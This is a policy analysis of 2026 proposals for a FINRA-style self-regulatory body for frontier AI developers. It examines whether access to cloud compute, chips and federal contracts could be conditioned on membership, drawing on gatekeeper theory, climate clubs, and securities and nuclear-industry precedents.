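# Making access to computing power, cloud services and government contracts depend on membership in an AI safety body

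## What is proposed, and by whom

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models. In 2026 several people and firms, including some of those companies, proposed that a private organization write safety rules for the group. The industry would fund the organization and a federal agency would oversee it. Anyone designing such a body has to decide what happens to companies that don't join. One option is a membership condition, a rule that allows suppliers or public agencies to deal with a developer only if it belongs to the body. Cloud providers would refuse to rent computing power to nonmembers, chip suppliers would refuse to sell them processors, and federal agencies would refuse to buy their products.

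Pieces of this arrangement appear in published proposals. The whole of it appears in none of them.

### Developers, training runs and suppliers

A frontier developer is a firm, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A training run is the single large computation that produces a model. It occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and regulators measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations it performs, called floating point operations (FLOP). Several of the 2026 proposals provisionally set the line between frontier models and the rest at 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 chips running without a pause would need nearly four months to reach that number.

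Few companies sell computing power (compute) on this scale. A developer can buy chips, chiefly from Nvidia, and put them in its own data center, or it can rent machines in the data centers of a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Google both trains frontier models and sells cloud services to other firms that train them. Developers also need compute after training, to run the finished model for customers, and many customers use a model through a cloud provider that hosts it. Renting out machines for training and hosting a finished model are different services, so a rule about one does not automatically cover the other.

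### FINRA, the borrowed model

Most of the proposals borrow the idea of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) from finance. An SRO is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. Nearly everyone cites the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which governs American securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

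Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how FINRA works. Brokerage firms and their representatives may not trade securities unless the firm is a member. A company that wants to list its shares can choose among stock exchanges, which are self-regulatory organizations with differing rules, but a brokerage firm has no alternative to FINRA. More than 3,000 firms belong. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA writes the rules on customer protection, record-keeping, supervision of employees and much else, within limits that the SEC sets and subject to its approval. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A full rewrite of a rule goes out for public comment first and often takes a few months.

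FINRA's staff examine members and investigate suspected breaches. Penalties range from fines and restitution, through suspension, to a permanent bar, which puts a broker out of business. A member can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

The law forbids a broker to trade unless it is a member of FINRA, but it does not require banks, landlords or software vendors to turn non-members away. A membership condition for AI would put the legal duty on the supplier instead. This would depart from the FINRA model even where the safety body itself closely copies FINRA.

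The AI industry already has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. When Thomas wrote in April, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. The Forum cannot make anyone join, and no government agency supervises it.

### From April to August 2026

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published that first proposal on April 29. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds, perhaps of compute, revenue and research spending, to join an SRO. The agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as that organization. Each member would hold a board seat alongside independent directors, and member fees would pay for staff at market wages. In his example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to submit the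 results of further safety tests before release. If it released the model without submitting them, the SRO could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. In extreme cases, the SRO could bar the developer from operating.

Thomas wants membership to be compulsory because developers compete with each other. A developer that spends more time on safety will release later and lose customers, so each firm is tempted to cut corners as long as its rivals can. Thomas points to Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, citing its competitors' pace. A voluntary safety body would not solve this problem, so his argument requires every frontier developer to join. In April he proposed to compel them by statute alone and did not ask suppliers to refuse anyone.

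In June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a voluntary framework for early government access to top models. The access runs up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. That same month, the government used export controls, an older and much stronger power, to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 altogether. OpenAI changed a release at the government's request. Both companies called the moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Much of the industry's desire for a standing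 regulator that summer seems to come from this episode.

Google put forward its own design the same month in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Its safety body is a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which would sit under a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy and have independent directors and industry representatives on its board. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. Google accepts 10²⁶ operations as a first criterion but wants to replace it promptly with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each developer would publish a safety framework, hire outside auditors once a year to check that it follows its own procedures, and attest to the FARO before any materially new release that it has done so. The FARO would receive the audit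 reports in confidence. Once it had settled on technical standards, auditors could test against those. The part of the paper on frontier models proposes no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part and no condition on hosting, government purchases or compute.

On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave the idea its widest audience in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposes a standards body that would define frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Developers would at first share models with it voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, wherever they were made and whether or not they were openly released. If the situation became serious enough, the body might also coordinate a slowdown among the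 leading developers. The eventual sanction is exclusion from the American market, but a developer that failed or skipped the test could still buy chips, rent machines and train models.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the plans of rival chief executives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block releases from the agency's first day. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage for compliance. Of the executives' plans, Altman's most resembles a membership condition, because it would withhold something outsiders want. But outsiders would lose access to finished models and their customers, and a developer that can train its own frontier model does not need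 other developers' models.

The first report that the administration had a similar plan came three days after Hassabis's essay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. It would create an independent regulator, similar to FINRA, that reports to the SEC. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and Claims Journal added that the type of tests, the funding and the SEC's exact role remained unclear. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan.

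Thomas returned to the subject on July 30 with *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the most detailed design so far. It keeps membership by statute and sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations for now. The supervising agency, not the SRO, would update the threshold and could designate individual firms that had arranged their affairs to stay below it. Thomas would build the agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates frontier models. The SRO's independent governors would outnumber its industry governors by two or three, much as FINRA's 12 public governors outnumber its 10 from industry. Developers would elect their representatives instead of holding a seat each. Even models for a developer's internal use would have to pass safety evaluations. If the SRO did not produce an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency could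 write it.

The July version would also replace the fees that developers paid in the April version with a charge on compute providers, who would pass it on to all their customers. Thomas argues that this spreads the cost over the whole industry, including foreign models that run on American machines, and weakens any single developer's hold over the budget. The charge brings suppliers into the scheme for the first time, though only as a source of revenue. Separately, Thomas proposes that cloud hosts could not offer a foreign model that the SRO had not certified, and that the government could tie its purchases to compliance with approved standards.

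The administration had circulated a draft executive order that called for an SRO for developers of state-of-the-art models, according to two people who had seen it, but the order had stalled by August, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained any condition on suppliers.

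### The accord and what has followed

What the White House produced instead was a pledge. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the last two words being his preferred name for AI. The signers were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (by then part of SpaceX) and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

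- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. The text creates no new legal requirement, but it says that codifying the measures in law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only a start, whereas the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

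Two of the signers could apply a membership condition: Nvidia, the leading chip supplier, and Google, a large cloud provider. However, the document they signed is about how companies train and deploy their own models. Its reported terms place no duty on Nvidia as a seller of chips or on Google as a provider of computing power. Amazon and Microsoft, the other two big cloud providers, did not sign.

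Trump followed the accord in early October with a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. It reports to the president and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day window for advice on how the government should handle AI, and it commissioned the president's science advisers to report on risks (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The window closes in mid-February 2027.

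In December the six signers accepted deadlines for their pledges. By December 31 each is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A signer that missed every deadline would lose its good standing with the administration but not its access to chips.

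At the end of 2026, Congress is so far moving toward a government regulator rather than a self-regulatory organization (SRO), though an SRO could still be included in legislation. Democrats take control of Congress in January. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that would give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three current bills that would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversee developers directly.

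### Which conditions the proposals contain

A condition can apply at four points: when a developer puts a model on the market, when a cloud provider hosts it, when the government buys it, and when a developer obtains the compute to train it. The table shows which conditions each plan includes for frontier models.

| Plan | Market access | Hosting | Federal purchases | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
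| Thomas, April | Required tests before release; SRO can suspend a model or bar a firm | None | None | None |
| Google, June | Attestation to the FARO before a materially new release | None | None | None |
| Hassabis, July | Voluntary review, later a compulsory pass | None | None | None |
| Treasury-backed plan, as Claims Journal reported it | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Thomas, July | Required evaluations before deployment | Ban on uncertified foreign models | Compliance with approved standards | Levy on providers, no limit on whom they serve |
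| White House Accord, as Mascellino reported it | None | None | None | None |

None of the published plans combines all three levers of cloud services, chips and federal contracts. Thomas's July article comes closest, but its hosting ban applies only to finished foreign models, and its purchasing rule requires compliance rather than membership. It does not cover chip sales, and it would let any developer with enough money rent machines for a training run. The published proposals therefore include compulsory membership, market access and a limited use of hosting and procurement. Requiring cloud providers and chip suppliers to turn away non-members, and agencies to buy only from members, extends those proposals and needs its own justification. Support from Hassabis or Google for a FINRA-style body is not evidence that either would support these requirements.

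### Belonging and complying

Thomas would tie federal purchases to compliance rather than membership, and the distinction matters. A member accepts the safety body's jurisdiction by paying its share, admitting examiners and submitting to penalties, but it may still be breaking the rules on any given day. Bernie Madoff ran his fraud from inside a supervised industry, where, as Thomas observes, one dishonest firm can hide among thousands of brokers. Conversely, under the July plan, foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules without a vote or a board seat, and firms that deploy open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would answer to the supervising agency without joining the SRO.

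A supplier can check membership much more easily than compliance. A cloud provider could look up membership in a register, but only the safety body or an auditor with inside access can judge compliance. Hassabis's test also applies to a finished model, which passes or fails. A developer that wants to rent machines for its next training run has no finished model to show, so the supplier can only ask whether the firm is a member or how it did in its last audit. That makes membership a natural test for access to compute. An agency that buys the use of a particular model can ask about the model itself.

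The value of membership depends on the duties that come with it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that outside evaluators now see frontier models at the developer's discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. The FINRA-style plans leave open whether the new body would have guaranteed access. Without that access, a membership condition could push every developer into an organization that had no right to examine their models.

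### Three ways to impose a condition

Congress has the most complete route. By statute, it can require developers to join, as it did with brokers, forbid suppliers to serve those that do not, and protect members from antitrust suits when they coordinate on safety. Thomas considers legislation essential for a full SRO. The statute would have to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body's rules cannot take effect without government approval. Some courts have indicated that the supervising agency must also be able to edit the rules. If expulsion from the safety body also meant losing access to chips and cloud services, the agency would presumably need final approval over expulsions too. If Congress were willing to compel membership, however, it would not strictly need suppliers to enforce it. It would add the supplier rule mainly as a backstop against firms that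 ignored the law or operated beyond its reach.

The executive branch can act sooner, but with less authority. It decides what federal agencies buy, subject to the procurement statutes, and it licenses certain exports. The licensing power can have strong effects even without an SRO or a new statute, as it did in June, when Anthropic disabled two models. But an executive order directs the government's own agencies, and the president can order a private cloud provider to refuse a customer only if an existing law grants that power. Thomas suggests an intermediate option under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defense. The president could use it to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, exempt from antitrust liability. The resulting "proto-SRO" could draft testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, though developers could still decline to join.

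Suppliers could also act by themselves. A single cloud provider is generally free to refuse a customer, but an agreement among competing providers to refuse the same customer risks being an illegal group boycott under antitrust law, and a good motive may not protect it. Thomas treats antitrust exposure as an obstacle even for developers who only want to coordinate on safety standards, and an agreement to withhold compute from a rival or a customer would be more exposed. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the accord gives suppliers a statutory exemption. Without one, or a sponsored agreement of the kind Thomas describes that covered suppliers as well as developers, a joint refusal to serve non-members would be the quickest of the three routes to announce and probably the first to be challenged in court.

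## Why withholding supplies could make firms join

A developer whose suppliers serve only members can still refuse to join the safety body. It then has to find another way to train, and it will join only if membership costs less than the cheapest of the alternatives. If M is the cost of membership, the developer joins when

M < min (C + D + P + L)

C is the extra price an outsider pays for compute, and D is the cost of any delay. P is the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. L is the profit on contracts the outsider loses. L is unlikely to be zero because, as Lawfare has pointed out, the major developers already sell to the federal government and all want more of its business.

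A developer could stay out of the body by renting computing power abroad, building a data center, training a smaller model, or renting through another company's account. It needs only one of these, so the pressure to join depends on the least costly option. A rule that closed every American cloud to non-members would therefore put almost no pressure on a developer that could rent equivalent machines overseas at a similar price.

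### An invented example

Thomas puts the cost of compute for a frontier model at billions of dollars. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer needs to rent $2 billion of compute for a training run. As an outsider, it would pay 25% more and finish three months later, and the delay would cost it $400 million in sales. As a member, it would pay $50 million in fees and $100 million for safety testing, and waiting a month for the results would cost it $133 million at the same rate. A second developer faces the same membership costs but already has enough chips in its own data centers.

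| Cost, in millions of dollars | Developer that rents | Developer that owns |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer compute | 500 | 0 |
| Delay from staying out | 400 | 0 |
| Expected penalties and lost contracts | 0 | 0 |
| Total cost of staying out | 900 | 0 |
| Cost of membership | 283 | 283 |
| Choice | Joins | Stays out |

The renter saves $617 million by joining. Joining would cost the owner $283 million, and being refused supplies can't hurt it, at least until it next needs chips. If the government relied on fines alone and the owner had a one-in-five chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $1.4 billion to make the owner join.

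Real developers may own part of their compute and rent the rest. If the surcharge and the delay both shrink in proportion to the rented share, this developer joins only when it rents more than about 31% of the compute it needs. Even when it rents everything, it would do better to stay out if a supplier outside the arrangement could provide the compute immediately for a surcharge below 14%.

The same arithmetic limits how strict the safety body can be. It could impose further requirements costing up to $617 million before the renter left, but it could add none if it wanted to keep the owner. A safety body that relied on suppliers alone might therefore get every developer to join by asking very little of them.

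Membership also costs less when rivals have joined. Much of the $133 million is business lost to competitors who release sooner, and fewer customers leave if those competitors also have to wait a month. The first developer to join therefore bears the highest cost. This competitive pressure led Thomas to want compulsory membership, and it means a supplier condition has to provide the strongest incentive at the start.

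### Kraakman's tests for gatekeepers

Legal scholars use the word gatekeeper for a third party that can prevent misconduct by withholding its cooperation. The usual example is an accountant who refuses to certify false accounts. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should make such parties liable for wrongs they neither commit nor chiefly profit from. He proposed four conditions. First, the misconduct must be serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer can deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reasons of its own to intervene. Third, it must be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer's wishes or market alternatives. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce it to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

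Deterrence is weak where the harm is catastrophic. Thomas argues that developers discount their liability for a catastrophe because they could not pay the damages anyway. That is a good reason to act before the harm occurs, but it leaves open whether the government or suppliers should act. Refusing to join a safety body is a much easier offense to deter, because an American developer has a known address, large assets that the government could fine and valuable products that it could ban. By this reasoning, the government needs suppliers' help mainly with developers it can't reach or identify, and in the period before Congress passes a law.

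Suppliers have too little reason to intervene without a legal duty. A cloud provider is paid for the whole training run, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who are not its customers. In the invented example, the outsider offers $2.5 billion for its compute. A supplier with a 20% margin would give up $500 million by refusing. If regulators caught half of all forbidden sales, the penalty would need to exceed $1 billion to deter the sale.

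Reliability is the most doubtful of Kraakman's conditions here. Gilson (1990) considered lawyers as gatekeepers against abusive litigation, and asked separately whether lawyers would want the job and whether clients would let them do it. The same distinction is useful for compute. A large enough penalty can make a supplier willing to refuse a customer, but it can't stop that customer from going elsewhere or buying its own machines. Suppliers that also train frontier models have a conflict of interest, because refusing a customer may disable a competitor.

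A supplier can easily check whether a customer is on the register of members. It is harder to find out who controls a shell company, or whether five modest accounts belong to the same training run. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) describes a more demanding duty, under which regulators make large firms reserve a contractual right to inspect their business partners and punish violators. Van Loo warns that a badly designed version creates unaccountable private authority. A membership condition requires less of suppliers, but a supplier that applied it perfectly would still serve a reckless member and turn away a careful outsider.

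By Kraakman's tests, then, there is a fair case for placing a legal duty on suppliers as one part of enforcement. The case for relying on suppliers alone is weak, because the developers most able to resist are those that need suppliers least.

### Climate clubs

Kraakman's theory is about one wrongdoer and one gatekeeper. The competitive pressure among developers is closer to the problem among countries that Nordhaus (2015) studied in *Climate Clubs*. Each country pays for its own emissions cuts, but most of the benefit goes to others. In the simplest version of his model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the global damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Ten countries of equal size would each choose a tenth of the efficient price. With countries of their actual sizes, the average is about 12% of the efficient price.

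A treaty without penalties does only slightly better. As more countries join, the best price for the group rises further above the price each member would choose alone, so leaving becomes more attractive. When countries are identical, the only stable groups have two or three members.

Nordhaus's remedy is a club whose members keep a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not depend on the carbon content of the goods because its purpose is to make countries join. In his example, the carbon price is $25 and every high-income country except the United States has joined. The United States would be better off outside by $8.2 billion a year if there were no tariff, but a 4% tariff would make it better off inside by $44.1 billion. As an outsider it would lose $15.6 billion in trade, and as a member it would gain $36.7 billion from its own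 tariffs on non-members.

He then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. In 38 of the combinations, the simulation found a group that no set of regions would want to join or leave. In the other six, membership cycled among groups of similar size.

- With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price.
- At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a ton, tariffs of about 2% or more were enough for full participation.
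- At $50, a tariff of 5% or more secured over 90% of the possible gains.
- At $100, even a 10% tariff, the highest he tested, did not bring in every region.

Nordhaus also started the simulation from the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty with no penalties for outsiders, and the coalition collapsed every time.

The $100 result is the most relevant to AI. The cost of membership rose steeply with the carbon price, but the penalty for staying out did not. At medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining. A safety body could lose developers in the same way if it demanded expensive tests or long delays and the only penalty for staying out was a modest surcharge on compute.

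Several of the assumptions that make the club work are false for a few developers and a few suppliers. One is that the countries imposing the penalty profit from it. In the American example, about 70% of the swing comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States gains as a member, and 30% from the tariffs it avoids. A cloud provider, by contrast, loses money when it refuses a customer. Developers that join gain no tariff revenue, though they may benefit if a rival falls behind.

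Tariffs and refusals to supply also add up differently. An exporter outside the club pays the tariff in every member's market, so each new member adds to the penalty. But a developer can place its whole training run with one supplier, so refusals from nine suppliers out of ten may do it little harm if the tenth has enough machines.

Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he would amend trade law to forbid it. But a frontier developer is a very large customer, and it could threaten to take all its business away from a supplier, including the hosting of finished models. Nordhaus also rules out side payments, because they can break up a coalition. If three countries share 300 units equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Companies routinely bargain this way through discounts, investments and revenue shares. An excluded developer could offer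 a supplier equity in return for machines, and the terms might be secret, unlike those of a tariff.

The last difference is that a single holdout may matter more in AI than in climate policy. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, with a $50 carbon price and a 6% tariff, two regions stayed out and the club still produced gains of $228 billion a year. Damage in his model rises steadily with emissions, so partial participation helps a good deal. He notes that a catastrophic threshold would raise different problems, which he did not model. Thomas expects an AI safety body to have perhaps a dozen members. If one developer's model could cause the harm the body exists to prevent, much of the danger might remain even if eleven of twelve firms joined.

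Nordhaus presents his club as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal. It supports a limited conclusion about AI. A voluntary body without penalties will probably be small or undemanding, and a penalty can change that if it grows with the cost of following the rules. We can't use his percentages to work out how large a surcharge on compute would be enough.

### The brokers' discount

American brokers faced a penalty of this sort from 1939. The U.S. Congress passed the Maloney Act on June 25, 1938, to bring order to over-the-counter trading, which takes place directly between dealers instead of on an exchange. The law let brokers form associations and register them with the SEC. Under section 15A(i), an association's rules could forbid members from dealing with non-member brokers except at the prices, commissions and terms they offered the general public.

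This hurt non-members because dealers made their money from the difference between wholesale and retail prices. A non-member that bought securities from a member paid the retail price and had little or no margin on resale. McGowan (1974), in *The NASD*, lists other losses, including dealers' commissions on mutual funds and a share in underwriting, the business of selling new securities for the companies that issue them. The discounts could be small. When an Indiana utility sold $30 million of bonds in 1939, the agreement among the dealers let them sell to association members at a quarter of one percent below the public price, or $2,500 less on a $1 million order. A non-member could still buy the bonds, so the rule was much milder than a refusal to supply.

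The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, was the only general association that ever used the law. Its registration took effect on August 7, 1939. The NASD's own forerunner had 1,617 members in 1936, before the discount rule existed. By 1962, about 4,750 of the 5,785 brokers and dealers registered with the SEC, or 82%, belonged to the NASD. It had 4,470 members in 1970 and 3,665 at the end of 1973, after many firms had failed.

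These numbers are consistent with a strong incentive, but they don't show how much it mattered, because brokers had other reasons to organize. The crash of 1929 had ruined public confidence in them. From 1934, they were legally bound by a code of fair practice under the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency, until the Supreme Court struck down the agency's statute in 1935. The SEC then urged the industry to keep its code committee together while the two worked on new legislation. According to McGowan, 90% of registered brokers and dealers favored continuing the code, and they gave money to support it. He describes the alternative to the Maloney Act as detailed government regulation and a much larger SEC. Many firms may have joined mainly to avoid that.

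Nearly a fifth of registered firms also remained outside after more than two decades of the discount, though some may have done little business with other dealers. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. Going without the discount only made an outsider's business less profitable, whereas refusing compute to non-members would be closer to compulsory membership from the start.

In 1938 Congress attached conditions to the power it gave the NASD. The NASD had to admit any broker or dealer in the over-the-counter market, except those that had certain disciplinary records or fell outside membership limits the SEC had approved. A rejected applicant was entitled to notice of the specific grounds, a hearing and a written record. It could also appeal to the SEC, which could order the NASD to admit it. A member that appealed against expulsion remained a member while the SEC decided.

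In 1942 the members voted to require most firms to hold at least $5,000 in capital, but the SEC used its supervisory power to disallow the rule because it conflicted with the law's requirement of open membership. Despite these protections, the SEC Historical Society calls the wholesale privilege "government-sanctioned cartelization". A safety body that could cut a developer off from compute would have a stronger privilege and would need at least as much protection against misuse.

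The Act's discount rule applied only to brokers that belonged to no registered association, so brokers could have escaped it by joining a competing association with weaker rules. But according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, the NASD remained the only association registered under that section until 2001, when a futures association registered for a limited purpose. If governments recognized several AI safety bodies, suppliers would have to decide which memberships counted, and developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient body.

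### Nuclear operators and their insurer

The nuclear industry is a closer parallel because its members run a small number of very dangerous facilities. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects each plant and grades it from one, the best, to five. Congress's auditors found in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991) that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and worked through peer pressure and shared experience. That authority belonged to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

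The outside pressure came from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own. It covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement electricity when a reactor is out of service. GAO reported that INPO sent its evaluations to NEIL but not to the industry's liability insurers. By 2010 NEIL required each operator to be an active member of INPO. An operator that left had to notify NEIL promptly and show how it would arrange equivalent oversight. In practice, NEIL's board would quickly have discussed withdrawing the operator's cover. NEIL also rewarded good performance by charging lower premiums to plants with good INPO grades.

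In 2010, all 26 utilities that operated American reactors belonged to INPO. They ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. No operator had ever left, so nobody had tested the threat to withdraw insurance. The threat may have kept the utilities in, or they might have stayed without it.

The utilities had other reasons to stay. Every operator knew that another serious accident anywhere could end the business for all of them. INPO's president read out each site's grade to a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives, and those with poor grades had to explain themselves on the spot. The regulator, the NRC, reinforced this peer pressure. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's influence depended heavily on the NRC's power to close the plant. INPO reported serious problems from late 1984 at the plant, where inspectors found employees asleep at work. The NRC eventually ordered it to shut down,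 and several top executives lost their jobs after an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan to restart it.

Federal law also gives the operators a financial stake in each other's safety. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains that the Price-Anderson Act requires them to carry private liability insurance, then $300 million per site, and to pay retrospective premiums after an accident, so one operator's carelessness can cost its competitors money. NEIL's contracts have a similar effect. It can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium if it runs short of money, according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Nuclear power insurers ratings are affirmed*.

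NEIL can therefore gain by imposing the penalty, which is the condition in Nordhaus's model that cloud providers most clearly fail to meet. By dropping a badly run plant, the insurer gives up a premium but avoids a potentially enormous claim that its other members would have to help pay. A cloud provider gives up rent when it turns away a reckless developer, and it avoids almost no losses by doing so unless the law makes it liable for what the developer does.

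## Cloud providers as enforcers

A cloud provider keeps the machines it rents out and can end a customer's access at any point in a training run, whereas a chip seller can't take back a chip it has sold. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, gave this as a reason to control rented compute. At the time, American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but those companies could still rent them through the cloud, and no law required American providers to verify who was renting.

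Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers identify their customers as banks do, an idea Microsoft had already suggested. The requirement would apply to customers whose total operations exceeded a threshold, and a provider can work out that total from the chip-hours it bills. The provider would keep records on these customers, report any that matched a government profile of high risk, and refuse to serve those the government named. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they expected it to reduce American providers' market share and push China toward its own hardware.

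The following year, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to domestic customers and safety rules. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers told them and, in some cases, enforce the rules, for example by refusing compute to a customer without an AI developer license. A membership condition would require membership in the safety body instead of that license. Heim and colleagues meant the arrangement to complement, not replace, rules that bind developers directly.

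### From request to refusal

Neither paper describes a check on membership, but Heim and colleagues set out an example procedure for large workloads. With a membership check added, it would run roughly like this:

1. The provider lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model at a tolerable cost and speed. Only a request for hardware on the list starts the procedure, so nearly all customers never encounter it.
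2. The provider identifies the customer and its beneficial owner, meaning the person or company that ultimately controls it.
3. The customer declares what it will use the machines for. If the answer is frontier training, the provider looks the customer up in the safety body's register and refuses a non-member.
4. While the machines run, the provider adds up the compute and compares the pattern of use with the declaration.
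5. If they don't match, the provider asks for an explanation. Depending on the answer, it reports the customer and slows, suspends or ends the service.

The second step is hard because a customer can fake many of the details that providers already hold, such as names, identity documents, bank details, tax numbers and internet addresses. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. A provider could hardly do that for every customer, but it could for the few that want tens of thousands of chips.

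If cloud access depended on membership, the body would also need some form of provisional membership, open to firms before they train anything. Thomas's July design would extend membership to any entity that maintains a model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. A startup about to rent machines for its first frontier run has no such model, so a provider that applied this definition literally would turn it away. Thomas wants the criteria to cover startups that are developing new models.

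A frontier run lasts for months, so a developer's membership can be suspended in the middle of one. In the invented example above, a developer suspended three quarters of the way through a $2 billion run would already have spent $1.5 billion. It would not lose all of that, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. But the provider would have to know whether it may let the customer take the copy away, since another supplier could finish the run. Under the Maloney Act, an expelled broker stayed a member while the SEC heard its appeal. The same rule here would avoid the waste, but it would also let a developer finish a dangerous model during the appeal, so the supervising agency would need an emergency power to stop a run at once.

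Providers routinely cut off accounts, and doing so is technically simple. But according to Heim and colleagues, they cannot currently cut off a single model while keeping the rest of the account running unless they look at the customer's code or data. To stop one suspicious training run, a provider might therefore have to suspend a developer's whole account, including machines that serve the public.

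### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several large and small ones to find out what data providers record. Providers already record most of the data needed to enforce a membership condition.

| Record | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
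| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | No | The provider normally can't see it |

The billing record is the most useful because it is very hard to falsify and shows the most computing the customer can have done. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the chips would perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, so the customer could have crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. In practice, chips used for training operate well below their rated speed. At 40% of that speed, the total would be only 7 × 10²⁵, which is under the threshold. Heim and colleagues call this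 kind of estimate compute accounting. The provider can use it to clear a customer whose maximum is under the threshold without further inspection. If the maximum is above the threshold, the provider has to find out how fast the chips ran and whether they were training one model, training several small ones, or answering the public's questions.

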